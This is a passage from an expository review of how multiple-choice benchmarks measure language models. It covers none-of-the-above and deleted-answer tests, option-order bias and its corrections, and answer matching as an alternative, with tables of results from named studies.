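| o3-mini | 65 of 68 | 54 of 68 | 16.2 (10.8–29.7) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 | 29 of 68 | 38.2 (27.0–51.4) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost 18 to 25 questions each, though the article's text and table are inconsistent about which model had which loss. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would score the same on both versions, because the clinical reasoning is unchanged. This claim is too strong, because the model now has to reject three treatments instead of recognising one, and a good reasoner could find that harder even though the medicine is the same. Their data show that the models are bad at rejecting all three treatments, but don't show that they answered the original questions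 by matching patterns.

*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) has the same issue. One of its seven "semantically equivalent" versions of each medical question replaces the correct option with a none option, and its main reliability score credits a model only if it gets all seven right. A model whose answers never changed under reordering or relabelling would still fail every question where it didn't choose the none option.

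### Assuming that one option must be right

Exam questions normally list the correct answer, so a model may reasonably assume that one of the options is right. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, tested this assumption with simple addition questions that offered two wrong sums and no "none of the above" option. One prompt warned that the answer might not be listed, another gave no warning, and a third told the model to choose an option anyway. The researchers counted a reply as a success if the model objected or wrote the correct sum. The table gives success rates in percent, with accuracy on ordinary two-option questions for comparison. "Aligned" models have had further training on human preferences, which base models lack.

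| Model | Ordinary questions | Warned | No notice | Told to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 99.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.5 | 100 | 42.5 | 91.5 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, base | 100 | 100 | 99.0 | 95.5 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, aligned | 89.1 | 53.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, aligned | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet could tell that both sums were wrong, because it went from almost never objecting to almost always objecting when given a single warning. Its failure to object without the warning is therefore little evidence of poor arithmetic. GPT-4o still chose one of the sums when warned, but every prompt also included the instruction "Respond solely with A or B", so choosing one complied with the prompt.

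Góral and colleagues conclude that training models to be helpful can weaken their judgement. The two Qwen models fit this, but the aligned DeepSeekMath model objected every time. Base models are also worse at following format instructions, and one that ignored the instruction to answer with a letter and wrote the sum instead would have counted as a success. Small changes in the prompt also had large effects. On one set of additions, Llama 3.1 405B scored 42.5% with the original instruction and averaged 80.2% over six wordings. Asking for step-by-step reasoning produced large gains as well.

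The researchers gave 50 people 27 ordinary questions and three with no right option. On average, people noticed 2.02 of the three, and 14 people noticed none. The paper also reports that over 80% struggled, but this can't be right if the other two figures are correct, because they imply that at least 29 of the 50 people noticed all three.

### Questions the model had always answered correctly

In most of these experiments, a model might choose a wrong option because it never knew the right answer. Kim and Jung (2026) addressed this in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* by first asking each model the original questions three times. They then deleted the correct option and separately analyzed the questions the model had answered correctly every time. They used 1,118 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, each with nine options after the deletion.

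Under the scoring rule in the prompt, a correct answer earned four points, a wrong answer lost one and "ABSTAIN" scored zero. The prompt also instructed the model to abstain if none of the choices was correct. The table shows percentages averaged over three runs with step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Invalid forced choice, all questions | Invalid forced choice, always-correct questions |
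|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3 | 11.6 | 10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7 | 20.7 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.3 | 31.0 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78.1 | 52.2 | 45.5 |

GPT-5 chose an invalid option on about 110 of the 1,080 questions it had always answered correctly, and about half the time on the other 38. Those 38 questions barely affect its overall rate, but GPT-4.1 nano had 392 questions that it had not always answered correctly, and they raised its rate by almost seven points. Without the restriction to always-correct questions, a weak model's ignorance would look like a failure to reject the list. The models still aren't directly comparable, because each has its own set of always-correct questions. The restriction also doesn't prove that a model could have produced the answer without options, since it may have ruled out the same nine distractors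 three times.

The scoring rule rewards some guessing. If a model gives a probability *p* that its chosen option is correct, answering beats abstaining on average when

4p − (1 − p) > 0, or p > 1/5

With a penalty of half a point the threshold is 1/9, and with a penalty of two points it is 1/3. A model that followed this arithmetic should abstain more as the penalty grows. Kim and Jung tried all three penalties on six models, and no model's rate on always-correct questions changed by more than 1.5 percentage points. Either the models ignored the size of the penalty, or their uncertainty rarely fell in the range where it would change the best choice.

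The instruction made far more difference. The table gives the rate (%) of invalid forced choices on always-correct questions under three instructions with the same scoring rule.

| Model | Scoring rule only | Abstain if unsure | Abstain if no choice is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 23.5 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 23.4 | 20.8 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.1 | 48.2 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 75.7 | 65.0 | 45.5 |
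| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2 | 32.5 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 21.7 | 22.8 | 13.6 |

Telling models to abstain if unsure helped only three of the six. That makes sense for questions a model can solve, because it isn't unsure of the answer. Telling models that the list of options might be faulty helped all six, and removed more than two thirds of Gemini 3.0 Flash's errors. Much of the problem therefore comes from models assuming that one option is right. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were given only the most explicit instruction, so their error rates might well have been higher under the others.

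Kim and Jung did not offer "ABSTAIN" on questions that still had their correct option, so a model that abstained too readily would score very well, and their design could not detect the problem.

### Settling for the closest option

Errors remained even with the explicit instruction. In one example that Kim and Jung print, GPT-5 mini correctly calculated the sum of an infinite series as about 1.582. With 1.581 deleted from the list, it wrote that the closest choice was 1.618 and picked that. In another, it worked out that the answer was 3 and noted that 3 was not among the choices. It then recalled a related theorem whose answer is 6 and concluded that the question must have intended 6. Not knowing the answer can't explain these two errors, since the model had worked it out both times, but two chosen examples can't show how common such errors are.

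If models settle for the closest option, they should choose "None of the above" more often when no other option is close. Atabuzzaman and colleagues found some evidence for this in tests with photographs. They replaced the correct description with "None of the above" and kept three wrong ones. When the photographs showed birds and the wrong descriptions were of other birds, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the none option only 3.2% of the time and InternVL 2.5-8B 17.7%. On an easier set of dog photographs, where the wrong options came from unrelated subjects, both chose it almost every time. Both models can evidently use a none option, so neither its wording nor a fixed tendency to treat one of the descriptions as correct can fully explain their failures with birds.

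Góral and colleagues found a different result when they offered nouns such as "chair" and "apple" as answers to addition problems. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku always picked one, while Llama 3.1 405B and the base Qwen2-Math-7B never did. A chair isn't close to any sum, so the first two models weren't choosing the nearest answer. They were more likely following the prompt, which required a letter and offered no "none of the above" option.

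### When a remaining option is defensible

Sometimes the model is right to choose one of the options left after the labelled answer is deleted. Kim and Jung give an example in which a zoo has 15 toucans and 60 parrots, and the question asks for the ratio. The labelled answer is 1:04, but 15:60 is also on the list and stays there. Tam and colleagues warn against questions with a natural progression, such as one whose correct answer is "a fetus" and whose distractors include "an embryo". Once "a fetus" is deleted, "an embryo" looks like a fair answer because it is the stage just before.

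To find such cases, Kim and Jung had ChatGPT and Gemini screen 1,237 questions and then reviewed the candidates themselves. They removed 47 questions with doubtful labels and 72 where another option might be correct. On always-correct questions, removing them lowered GPT-5's rate of invalid forced choices from 13.5% to 10.2% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 23.0% to 19.4%. Faulty questions accounted for roughly a quarter of GPT-5's apparent errors and a sixth of Claude's. The screening may have missed some, but to explain the remaining errors, it would need to have missed several times as many as it found.

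In other subjects, it is harder to make sure that none of the remaining options is defensible. Kim and Jung also tested GPT-5 mini on 340 screened MMLU questions from many subjects. Its rate on always-correct questions was 42.2%, compared with 12.8% in mathematics. The models may be worse at rejecting options outside mathematics, or the line between correct and incorrect may be less clear in other subjects. In the medical study, about a third of the questions failed the clinician's check, so studies that replace correct options automatically probably include many questions that still have a defensible answer among the options.

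### Controls for an extraction test

An evaluator can test each explanation by changing one thing at a time. The table shows how this would work for the Mara Lind twin item and similar items.

| Possible cause of a wrong choice | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised answer | Compare published texts with newly invented ones of equal difficulty | More errors on the published texts |
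| Assumption that one option is right | State in the prompt that the list may lack the answer | Fewer errors after the statement |
| Settling for the closest option | Replace Halden Bank with a company from another text | Fewer errors when no option is close |
| Defensible remaining option | Have people check the passage against the shortened list | Errors concentrated on the items they flag |
| Ignorance of the answer | Ask the original item several times, in different orders | Errors concentrated on items the model sometimes missed |
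| Dislike of the none option's wording | Try several wordings | Error rate changes with the wording |

A model's errors can have several causes at once. In mathematics, the explicit instruction cut Gemini 3.0 Flash's error rate from 31% to 9%. Some of the remaining errors might come from settling, and a few from faulty questions. A model cannot have memorised the answer to a question about an invented sentence, such as the one about Lind.

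### Measuring both errors together

Eltahir and colleagues measured false answers and needless declining on the same questions. For each group of five questions about a QuALITY passage, they removed two correct answers and compared three formats. The first used the pooled list, with an instruction that allowed "none". The other two presented each question separately with three options. One of these allowed "none" in the instruction, and the other printed "None of these answers is correct" as a fourth option. The first three columns of results show how often, in percent, the models chose a listed option when the right one was missing. The last two show how often the models declined when it was there.

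| Model | False answer, pooled | False answer, instruction | False answer, printed option | Needless declining, pooled | Needless declining, printed option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 20.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27.8 | 17.3 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.8 | 30.0 | 24.2 | 4.6 | 16.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.7 | 57.2 | 44.0 | 2.6 | 13.1 |
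| Qwen3-32B | 99.3 | 77.7 | 52.2 | 0.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.8 | 97.5 | 45.7 | 0.0 | 18.9 |

Compared with the pooled list, the printed option reduced false answers for all eleven models and increased needless declining for all but Gemini 3.8 Flash. With the printed option, Qwen3-8B declined on more than half of the questions that had no right answer, although its pooled result alone would suggest that it can't decline at all. A rate of false answers is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the format.

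The pooled list differs from the printed version in length as well as in the none option. The two formats with separate questions give a cleaner comparison because both list three ordinary options. There, printing the none option still more than halved Qwen3-8B's false answers but reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's by less than two points. A weak model may need the none option to have its own letter, while a strong one can follow the instruction without it.

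Adding the two error rates helps show whether a model has become better at telling the cases apart or only more willing to decline. Between the pooled and printed formats, the total for Gemini 3.6 Flash fell only from 42.2 to 39.0, so one kind of error mostly replaced the other. The total for Flash-Lite fell from 74.4 to 40.6, so it did become better at telling the cases apart.

Training can shift this balance too. Tam and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on its own answers to MMLU questions, including versions with a none option. They tried supervised fine-tuning, which used only correct answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which used pairs of correct and incorrect answers. They trained the comparison model only on ordinary questions. The table gives accuracy in percent, including on GPQA, which was not in the training data.

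| Test | Ordinary training | Supervised | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, no none option added | 63.2 | 62.5 | 63.6 |
| MMLU, none option right | 28.5 | 49.5 | 57.7 |
| MMLU, none option wrong | 64.1 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| GPQA, none option right | 18.2 | 24.2 | 38.9 |
| GPQA, none option wrong | 39.0 | 34.9 | 30.0 |

DPO doubled accuracy on MMLU questions where the none option was right, and the gain carried over to GPQA. It also lowered accuracy by about nine points on both tests when the none option was wrong. The gains are larger than the losses, so the model learned something about when to reject all the other options, but some of the improvement came from choosing the none option more often.

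A model can also choose "none of the above" because it can't tell which answer is right. Atabuzzaman and colleagues blurred their photographs and added "None of the above" while leaving the correct description on the list. InternVL 2.5-8B chose the none option 85% to 97% of the time, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B only 5% to 10%. The researchers regard InternVL's behaviour as appropriate caution, which it probably is for a user, but the answer was still false because the correct description was listed. If an extraction test uses damaged scans or incomplete passages, a separate "cannot tell from the text" option would let a model express uncertainty without rejecting every listed answer.

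## Which corrections for option order work, and what do they leave behind?

An evaluator who finds that a model's answers depend on option order can correct the scores, change the prompt or change the model. The easiest fix to try is adding a sentence to the prompt, but this doesn't seem to help. When Zheng and colleagues told gpt-3.5-turbo that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them fairly, its RStd on MMLU rose from 5.5 to 6.1.

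### Correcting the scores

In this example with invented numbers, a model answers the museum question with only two options. With "Repairs to the roof" at A and "A burst pipe" at B, the model gives A a probability of 0.60 and B 0.40. With the options swapped, it gives A 0.784 and B 0.216. It picks A both times, so its answer changes from the roof repairs to the burst pipe.

One correction averages each option's probability over the orderings. The pipe gets (0.40 + 0.784) / 2 = 0.592 and the roof gets 0.408, so the corrected answer is the pipe. With K options, averaging over the cyclic orderings takes K calls per question, and averaging over all orderings takes K!, which is 24 for four options. If a model returns only text, the evaluator can instead take a majority vote of its answers across the orderings.

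PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation", is the cheaper method that Zheng and colleagues proposed. It starts from the product described earlier, in which the probability of a letter depends on the model's preference for that letter (the prior) and its support for the option beside it. PriDe assumes that reordering the options changes neither of these and only changes which option is beside which letter. Over the K rotations, every letter then stands beside every option once. If the evaluator averages the logarithm of a letter's probability over the rotations, the support for the options adds the same amount to every letter, and only the prior can make the letters differ:

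prior for a letter ∝ exp(average over rotations of log observed probability of that letter)

In the example, A has √(0.60 × 0.784) = 0.686 and B has √(0.40 × 0.216) = 0.294. Rescaled to sum to one, the prior is 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B. The correction divides it out:

corrected probability of an option ∝ observed probability of its letter / prior for that letter

In the first ordering, this gives 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.857 for the roof and 0.40 / 0.30 = 1.333 for the pipe. After rescaling, these become 0.39 and 0.61, so the answer switches from A to B.

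The method needs fewer calls because it reuses the prior. The evaluator rotates the options in perhaps 5% of the questions, averages the priors found there and applies the result to the other 95%, which need only one call each. With four options, that averages 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 = 1.15 calls per question instead of four. The method also needs probabilities from the model. gpt-3.5-turbo didn't return any, so Zheng and colleagues approximated them by sampling 100 answers.

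The estimated prior seems to reflect a real bias in the model. When Ok, Park and Lee divided each model's answer probabilities by its estimated prior, accuracy rose by about 0.5 points on average. When they assigned the same prior to the wrong letters, accuracy fell by about 0.6 points. A prior estimated on one group of MMLU subjects also reduced the bias on other groups and on ARC, although accuracy sometimes dropped slightly when the subjects were very different. Zheng and colleagues therefore advise estimating the prior again when the questions change. They also found that PriDe mostly changed answers the model had little confidence in, usually to the option that had ranked second.

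The reversal product, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2024, calls the model twice, once with the options in one order and once with them reversed, and multiplies the two probabilities that each option receives. Multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms, so each option's log score includes the sum of the model's preferences for the two letters it appeared under. With four options, reversing the order swaps the options at A and D and those at B and C. The table shows the effect on three possible letter preferences, given as amounts added to the log-probability of each letter.

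| Preference | A | B | C | D | Total for an option at A and D | Total for an option at B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline from A to D | +3 | +1 | −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Outer letters over inner ones | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| A only | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +2 | −2 |

Combining a model's scores from the original and reversed option orders completely cancels a preference that declines steadily from A to D, because each option's total bias across the two orders is zero. A preference for the outer letters survives in full, and a preference for A alone becomes a weaker one for both A and D. Experiments by Ok, Park and Lee confirmed this by adding preferences of known shape to models' scores on MMLU. Adding a steady decline changed none of the reversal product's answers, while an added preference for outer over inner letters was not removed. PriDe largely removed every shape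 they tried. The models' own preferences were mixtures of shapes, and on four-option tests about half of a typical preference survived the reversal.

### The same improvement in RStd, different flips

The researchers Ok, Park and Lee compared these corrections on the same questions, using open models and benchmarks with at least three options. They also tested a variant of batch calibration, which resembles PriDe but estimates the prior from plain averages of the letter probabilities. The accuracy range (between a model's best and worst letter for the correct answers) and rank reversals are the same measures as earlier. The last four columns give percentage points.

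| Correction | Accuracy range (points) | Rank reversals (% of pairs) | Questions that stopped flipping | Questions that started flipping | Change in accuracy | Change in stably wrong questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 15.4 | – | – | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4 | 3.5 | 2.7 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Batch calibration | 8.2 | 15.4 | 2.6 | 1.3 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Reversal product | 8.2 | 10.6 | 15.9 | 0.9 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
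| PriDe, then reversal | 5.3 | 10.6 | 16.7 | 1.0 | +2.9 | +6.6 |
| Batch, then reversal | 4.6 | 10.5 | 16.9 | 0.9 | +2.9 | +6.8 |

PriDe and the reversal product both cut RStd from 6.4 to 3.6 percentage points, so reporting only RStd would hide the difference between them. PriDe left the flip rate almost unchanged, because nearly as many questions started flipping as stopped, though fewer of the flipping answers landed on the model's favourite letter. The reversal product removed about a third of the flips and was the only basic correction that reduced rank reversals.

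If PriDe's assumption held exactly and the prior were known for each question, dividing out the prior would make the answers agree in every ordering. Most of the flips remain, so at least one of these conditions fails. The model's preference may differ from question to question, while PriDe applies one average to all of them. The model's support for an option may also depend on the order, or the estimate of the prior may be poor. The paper by Ok, Park and Lee doesn't separate these causes.

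The reversal product also makes some wrong answers consistent. Of the questions whose answers stopped changing with option order, about two in five settled on a wrong option. The model might have answered such a question correctly in two of the four orderings before the correction and in none afterwards. Accuracy still rose, because more questions settled on the right option than on a wrong one. The correction usually didn't introduce a new mistake. In nine of ten newly stable wrong answers, the model had already picked that option most often across the orderings.

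Combining a prior correction with the reversal product narrowed the accuracy range more than either method alone, because each removes preferences that the other leaves. The combination did not reduce rank reversals any further than the reversal product alone did.

### Changing the prompt

Prompting strategies are meant to prevent option order from influencing the answer. In two-stage prompting, the model first writes an answer without seeing the options, then picks the matching option in a second call. Hanna and Feng tested this on the four fairly small models whose uncorrected flip rates appear earlier. The table shows MMLU results with ordinary and two-stage prompting.

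| Model | Accuracy (%) | Flip rate (%) | RStd |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 → 81.6 | 20.3 → 12.6 | 2.02 → 0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 → 83.1 | 22.5 → 16.5 | 0.42 → 1.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3 → 68.5 | 31.2 → 31.8 | 2.29 → 3.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1 → 59.4 | 54.7 → 49.4 | 5.56 → 8.81 |

For GPT-4.1 mini, two-stage prompting removed more than a third of the flips without a clear change in accuracy. Qwen lost almost six points of accuracy and became no more stable. On ARC, the strategy was mostly harmful. Llama's flip rate rose from 30.0% to 36.3% and its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 70.0%. If a model's free answer resembles none of the options, the model may still face the same close choice, but with less information.

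The comparison also slightly favours two-stage prompting. The model wrote its free answer once, and the researchers repeated only the matching call when they rotated the options, so variation in the free answer could not cause a flip. Llama's results are even less certain because its one-stage and two-stage prompts ran on different deployments.

A correction can eliminate flips and still make answers much less accurate. Hanna and Feng replaced the second call with a program that matched the free answer to an option by shared text or similar meaning. The program ignores option order, so the flip rate was zero, but accuracy on MMLU fell to between 37% and 47%. Part of the drop came from 155 to 230 questions per model that could not be scored and were counted as wrong. When the models saw the options before writing their answers, the same program scored 83.4% for GPT-4.1 mini and 86.2% for Claude,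 so the matching was not the main problem.

Asking a model to reason before it answers works better, at least for accuracy. The next table compares reasoning with a majority vote over the four rotations, again in percent on MMLU.

| Model | One call | Vote over four calls | One call with reasoning | Vote with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 | 82.1 | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 85.4 | 86.8 | 90.3 |
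| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3 | 75.2 | 75.3 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1 | 61.9 | 65.6 | 70.7 |

The vote took four calls and gained between 0.3 and 2.8 points. A single call with reasoning did at least as well for every model, but it produces more text, so the difference in compute depends on how long the model reasons. Claude's gains are hard to interpret because 35 of its direct replies could not be scored.

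Reasoning did not reliably make answers more stable. GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate fell by about seven percentage points, while Qwen's rose by two and a half. Llama's fell only from 54.7% to 53.3%, but its RStd dropped from 5.56 to 0.81. Since RStd is the flip rate times the spread of the flipping questions' accuracy across letters, that spread must have fallen from about 10 points to 1.5. Llama still changed its answer on more than half of the questions, but its accuracy no longer depended much on which letter the correct option had.

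### Pruning and an extra option

When a model's weights are available, an evaluator or developer can try to remove the bias by editing them. In *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025) shuffled the options of 32 questions and computed the average difference between the model's internal states when it answered correctly and when it answered incorrectly. They used this average as a "bias vector". In the model's last matrix, which turns its internal state into token probabilities, they then set to zero the rows that interacted most strongly with this vector. In two of the three models they removed 32 rows, about 0.002% of all the weights.

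Their other method needs no access to the weights. It adds "I don't know" to the options and then takes the most probable of the original ones, so "I don't know" can never be the answer. The table gives accuracy on ARC in percent.

| Model | Original | Pruned | Extra option | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 52.3 | 56.7 | 60.7 | 65.3 |
| Bloomz-7b1 | 43.9 | 46.8 | 48.9 | 48.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.4 | 67.2 | 69.8 | 69.5 |

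The paper's headline improvement of 24.9% is relative to Llama's original score, which rose by 13 points. Pruning did not help Mistral, and most of the benefit for the other models came from the extra option.

These scores come from the probabilities of the first token, and much of Llama's gain may also come from making up for the weaknesses of that method. When Choi and colleagues instead let Llama write a reply and matched its text to the options, it scored 65.7% with no correction, as high as its first-token score with both corrections. The extra option then added only 1.2 points. This explanation doesn't fit the other two models, which scored lower on their written replies.

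The extra option also helped some closed models on some tests. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 71.4% on ARC but fell from 52.1% to 51.7% on a corrected version of MMLU. Choi and colleagues chose "I don't know" because they found more bias in wrong answers and thought that letting models express uncertainty might reduce it. The wording matters, but an option that expresses no uncertainty can also help. Adding "I know the answer" instead raised Llama's accuracy on the corrected MMLU from 41.8% to 45.6%, though it cut Mistral's from 46.4% to 9.7%. The study measured how accuracy and choices varied across letters, not how many answers flipped, so we can't tell whether individual answers became more stable.

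### Training on several orders at once

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) changed the training instead, in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average reward. If each ordering of a question counts as a separate prompt, a model can do well in one order and badly in another without penalty. The permutation-aware version puts five orderings (the four rotations and the reverse) into one group, samples eight answers to each, and compares each answer's reward with the average for all 40.

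It also changes the reward. A correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1. An answer earns another +1 if it matches the group's single most common choice and −1 if it doesn't. Leaving aside small terms for length and format, this gives

| | Most common choice | Any other choice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | −2 |

When most of the group is wrong, a correct answer therefore gets no more reward than a wrong one that agrees with the majority. Accuracy still rose along with consistency, although the reward could in principle have made the model more consistently wrong, as the reversal product sometimes does. The table shows accuracy, then consistency, for Llama-3.1-8B over all 24 orders of each question. Consistency is the average share of the 24 orders that produce the model's most common answer.

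| Version | ARC | GPQA | TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, direct answer | 73.0 / 82.5 | 27.3 / 40.0 | 54.2 / 68.9 |
| Trained, direct answer | 86.5 / 89.9 | 31.0 / 54.1 | 66.5 / 77.9 |
| Original, with reasoning | 84.6 / 84.2 | 24.5 / 53.9 | 62.4 / 74.3 |
| Trained, with reasoning | 89.3 / 92.9 | 32.1 / 57.2 | 67.9 / 81.9 |

Training helped both with and without reasoning. Most of the improvement came from practising multiple-choice questions in varied orders. Ordinary GRPO on the same reordered questions reached a consistency of 92.1% on ARC, 55.6% on GPQA and 77.9% on TinyMMLU, and linking the orderings added another 0.8 to 4 points.

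The trained model also did better on the kind of reordering used in training, in which an option's letter and place change together. Its accuracy on ARC was 89.3% with this reordering, but 80.7% when only the letters changed and 80.9% when only the order of the labelled options changed. Its answers were still consistent in both cases, so the unfamiliar layouts mainly lowered its accuracy. Training on all 24 orders instead of five raised the share of TinyMMLU questions with a correct majority answer from 75% to 77%, but took nearly five times as much compute.

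### Hiding the order from the model

Another approach prevents option order from affecting the model's output. In a transformer, each token's state is updated with a weighted sum over the tokens it can draw on, and a sum is the same in any order. Order matters because each token also has a position number and can draw only on earlier tokens. In *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024) change both for the list of options, a method they call Set-Based Prompting. Every option starts at the same position number, and no option can draw on another, but the text after the list can draw on all of them. They prove that the model's output is then the same for every option order.

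The model needs both changes to read the options properly. *Set-LLM* (2025) makes this point about its own, similar design. Suppose the two options were "roof repairs" and "pipe burst". If only the position numbers changed, "roof" and "pipe" would share one number and "repairs" and "burst" the next, so the model could not tell this pair from "roof burst" and "pipe repairs".

Set-Based Prompting guarantees that a model's answer won't change with the order of the options, but not that the answer will be correct. On MMLU, the Llama 2 models did about as well with this method as with a typical ordering, or better, while Llama 3 did as badly as with its worst ordering. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that the models lose information because they can't compare the options while processing them, and that the altered inputs differ from anything seen in training. *Order Independence With Finetuning*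 (2025) addresses the second problem by training models on such inputs.

The method also requires access to the model's internals and separate code for each model family, so it doesn't work for models available only through a commercial interface. The options can't have letters or numbers either. When the researchers put numbers back, accuracy improved, but the method lost its guarantee because the numbers implied an order.

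An evaluator can get a similar effect from any model by having it score each option separately, as Hanna and Feng did in the test described earlier. This raised accuracy in only three of eight combinations of model and benchmark, and Qwen's accuracy on MMLU fell from 74.3% to 67.5%. Without the other options for comparison, the models' scores were often too coarse to separate the options. Qwen and Llama gave the same top score to two or more options on roughly a quarter of the MMLU questions, so an arbitrary tie-break decided the answer.

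### Does a corrected score hide the fault?

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues object that corrections like PriDe adjust the probabilities but leave the model's underlying error in place. Whether this matters depends on what the score is for. If an evaluator wants to compare how much two models know, removing a preference for the letter A makes the comparison fairer, and the preference won't affect people who ask the models open questions. If the model will be used to choose from lists, for example to pick an entity or fill in a form field, the preference will affect its choices.

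A majority vote over a fixed set of option orderings has a flip rate of zero by construction, but that figure applies only to a system that also votes when deployed, making four calls per question. Llama-3.1-8B's majority vote was 61.9% accurate on MMLU. If a user sends the same model a single request, the answer would have changed in another rotation on 54.7% of the questions.

The objection is weaker when the deployed system will use the correction too. PriDe adds little computation once the prior is known, so a developer with access to the model's probabilities could run it permanently, provided that the prior still suits the documents and prompts. Changing the model doesn't guarantee a more thorough fix either, since the trained Llama lost accuracy on unfamiliar layouts.

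A robustness check on an extracted value relies on the model's uncorrected answers. If a model chooses Orrin Shipping in three orderings and Halden Bank in the fourth, a majority vote returns Orrin Shipping and the item counts as correct. An evaluator who keeps only the result of the vote loses the Halden Bank answer, which showed that the value was in doubt.

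## Do multiple-choice scores agree with answers given without options?

People rarely give a chatbot a list of answers to choose from. Raman and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis of conversations shared by ChatGPT users, in which 7.2% of requests resembled multiple-choice questions. A model that does well when it can choose from a list could do worse in ordinary use, so some researchers want to replace multiple-choice questions with ones the model answers in its own words.

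Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, argue that a list of options changes the task from producing a right answer to separating it from a few wrong ones. A model that can judge whether any single answer is correct can also do multiple choice, by judging each option. The reverse doesn't hold, because picking the best option works only if one of them is right. When a question has a single right answer, a model that can produce it can also judge other answers by comparing them with its own. A model that can only judge might have to try an enormous number of candidates to find it. They accept that producing an answer can be easier than judging one when many answers are correct. They also object that options leak information, as the options-only experiments described earlier showed.

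### Answer matching

In answer matching, the tested model receives only the question and writes a reply. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, the reply and a reference answer, and decides whether the reply matches the reference. The matcher only has to compare two texts, whereas a "judge" model without a reference has to work out the answer itself. Chandak and colleagues' prompt requires the reply to contain at least as much information as the reference, so the reply "Labrador" matches the reference "dog". Numbers must agree to within 1%.

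They first tested the method on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems for which a program can reliably mark answers given without options. They used Scott's pi (π) to measure how well each method agreed with the program on Qwen2.5-7B's results. Scott's pi has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but it calculates chance agreement from the average of the two markers' pass rates.

| Method | Agreement with the program (π) |
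|---|---|
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Judge without a reference, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.72 |
| Matcher, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| Matcher, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |

In 85% of the disagreements between multiple choice and the program, the model got the question right only with options. Judging the options separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but agreement was only π = 0.43 because the two methods credited the model for different questions.

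No program could mark free answers to MMLU-Pro and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, so two of the researchers compared four models' replies with the reference answers by hand. The best matchers agreed with a human about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. This shows that a matcher can apply an answer key much as a person would, but it doesn't show that the key is correct.

Scoring free answers also changed the rankings of the 17 models. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell, while several small commercial chat models rose. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, even with DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher, because models write longer replies when given options. They often solve the problem first and then, if their answer isn't listed, try again or go through the options. In one example, Gemma 3 27B was asked for the total entropy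 change when a gas expands reversibly. It calculated about 2.9 J/K in both formats and, with options, chose 3.2 as the closest. The right answer is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains.

### What a matcher can get wrong

Many multiple-choice questions are too vague without their options. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions with a specific, unique answer, which removed more than half of their set. Many of the removed questions were in law, psychology and history, so the remaining set leaned towards science and mathematics. The museum question is also too vague without its options. If the reference answer is "a burst pipe" and a model writes "water damage", the matcher has to decide whether to accept a less specific but defensible answer.

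The matcher may also reject equivalent phrasings. Under the rule about information, "Orrin Shipping Ltd" should match "Orrin Shipping", but "Orrin" might not, even if the passage mentions only one company of that name. A reply that lists several answers, such as "a burst pipe or repairs to the roof", might pass, because the matcher's prompt allows additional correct answers but does not require the matcher to assess correctness. Chandak and colleagues did not test replies written to fool the matcher, and they suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside the matcher's results as a safeguard.

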